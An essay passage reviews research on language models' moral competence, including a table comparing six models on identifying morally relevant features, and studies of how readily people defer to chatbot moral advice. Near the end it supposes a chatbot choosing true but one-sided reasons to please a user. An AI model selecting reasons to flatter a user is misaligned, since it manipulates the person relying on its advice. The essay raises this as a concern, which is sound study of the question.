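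Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that a person should treat the output of a demonstrably reliable AI system as one reason to weigh with her other evidence, not as a replacement for her own reasons. This approach seems even more appropriate for moral questions, where nobody can demonstrate a system's reliability without relying on disputed moral judgments.

### Finding what matters in a story

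Much of the evidence that models are good at moral questions comes from tests in which the morally relevant facts are already picked out for them. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, usually from people. Only one gave a model raw information and required it to pick out what mattered morally, and only three tested whether models could tell when they needed to know more.

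*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating agreement with people as competence. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also predict their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger.

The researchers ran two experiments on six models from 2024 and early 2025. In the first, the models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 short moral stories from published research. Each respondent had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else it would help to know. The researchers kept the best human response to each story and had 590 other people compare the responses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features.

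The second experiment used 12 new stories that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant features. The study reports its results as log-odds, which the table converts into how often assessors would prefer the model's list of features to the public's.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
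|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features in the new stories. No model was significantly worse at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

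We would expect this drop if some models' moral concepts respond partly to the words that usually accompany wrongdoing, and less to the wrongdoing itself. The writer of a published story tends to say outright that someone broke a promise, whereas in ordinary life the promise may be a passing remark about Saturday in the middle of a description of a kitchen. But the models may also have done well on the published stories because they had seen them in training. The two experiments differed in their stories, human respondents and assessors, so the drop doesn't have a single clear cause. It was also modest, and newer models may do better.

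Kilov and colleagues measured moral skill by asking assessors which answer they preferred. This is a further difficulty for anyone who doubts, on debunking grounds, that such preferences track moral truth. In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the public. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with this task or the assessors couldn't tell that it had helped, in which case they may have misjudged the models too.

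The results matter for everyday use because a person describing a quarrel to a chatbot chooses which details to include. If she leaves out the remark about Saturday because she has forgotten it was a promise, the chatbot can't correct her. If she mentions it in passing, some models may overlook it.

### How far people defer

People say they don't trust machines on moral questions. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people particularly distrusted utilitarian advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned the AI adviser's grasp of morality, and none mentioned following it blindly.

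Experiments that measure changes in judgment have had different results. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 1,269 people a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, along with advice that either included an argument or didn't. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people followed ChatGPT's advice no more readily when it came with an argument, although they found it more plausible. It also reports evidence that people found the advice plausible because they had followed it, rather than the other way round. The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), adds that arguments made no more difference when the advice was attributed to a human moral adviser. It suggests that people may welcome any advice as an easy way out of a dilemma.

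Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary problems. In one, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. Participants moved towards whichever choice the advice favoured. Whether they thought the advice came from ChatGPT or a philosopher made no significant difference, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

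In a second study, some of the 490 participants first got advice from a deliberately bad chatbot. It told one person, whose teammates weren't doing their share, to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Participants thought poorly of this chatbot, but its later advice about the dilemma influenced them about as much as the same advice from a good one.

A third study, with 663 participants, varied the reasons given for the selfish choice. A recommendation without reasons, padded with a restatement of the problem, moved people about 7 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as one with sensible reasons. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel unappreciated, moved people about 7 points the other way, though the researchers hadn't predicted this. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough. But the sensible reasons were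 mostly that an extra $100 is useful, which participants already knew, so the study doesn't show that people would ignore a reason that was new to them.

Longer conversations can have lasting effects. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Each group's judgments moved towards its chatbot's theory. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.73 in concern for consequences.

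Chatbots with opposing theories each persuaded people, so a chatbot's persuasiveness is no evidence that it is right. Persuasion could also make later evidence misleading. If many people adopt a chatbot's view and then write about it or use it to rate answers, the next model will learn that view from them. Their agreement with the new model would then be partly due to the old model's influence.

### Reasons that people can check

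Defenders of AI advisers can reply that the source of advice needn't matter. Landes and colleagues explain how, despite their worries about deference. Suppose a friend who knows nothing about bicycles reminds you that you want one only for a flat, paved ride to work, so an expensive mountain bike would be a poor choice. You can see that he is right without trusting his judgment, and you could still see it if he were a habitual liar or if the reminder came from a language model.

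Moral advice can work this way too. A chatbot might tell the woman who wants to read her partner's messages that some are from his sister, who told him about her illness in confidence. The woman can check that this is true and see for herself why it matters. A debunking argument against the chatbot's concept of wrongness gives her no reason to ignore the sister, just as Marx's skin disease was no objection to his arguments. She doesn't need to know whether a human or an AI wrote the advice, which can be hard to tell. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people correctly distinguished human from AI justifications less than 75 percent of the time.

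This reply succeeds against a debunker who says models can't help anyone think about morality. People also seem to find such help valuable. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, found that readers rated GPT-4's answers to published dilemmas as no less useful than those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist, and 57 percent preferred GPT-4's answers when they had to choose.

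But checking each reason isn't enough if the chatbot has selected them to please her. It might mention that her partner once lied to her and that she has been anxious for weeks, which are both true and relevant, but leave out his sister. So she should also ask for the best case against what she wants to do. The experiments on deference suggest that many people won't do this once they have a recommendation. A developer could have the chatbot ask for the user's view first, then offer considerations on both sides and give a verdict only if she still wants one.

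Moral justification also comes to an end, as Kahane observed. If the woman keeps asking why it matters that the sister spoke in confidence, the chatbot can eventually say only that betrayal does harm and that such harm is bad. She can check this only against her own moral convictions.
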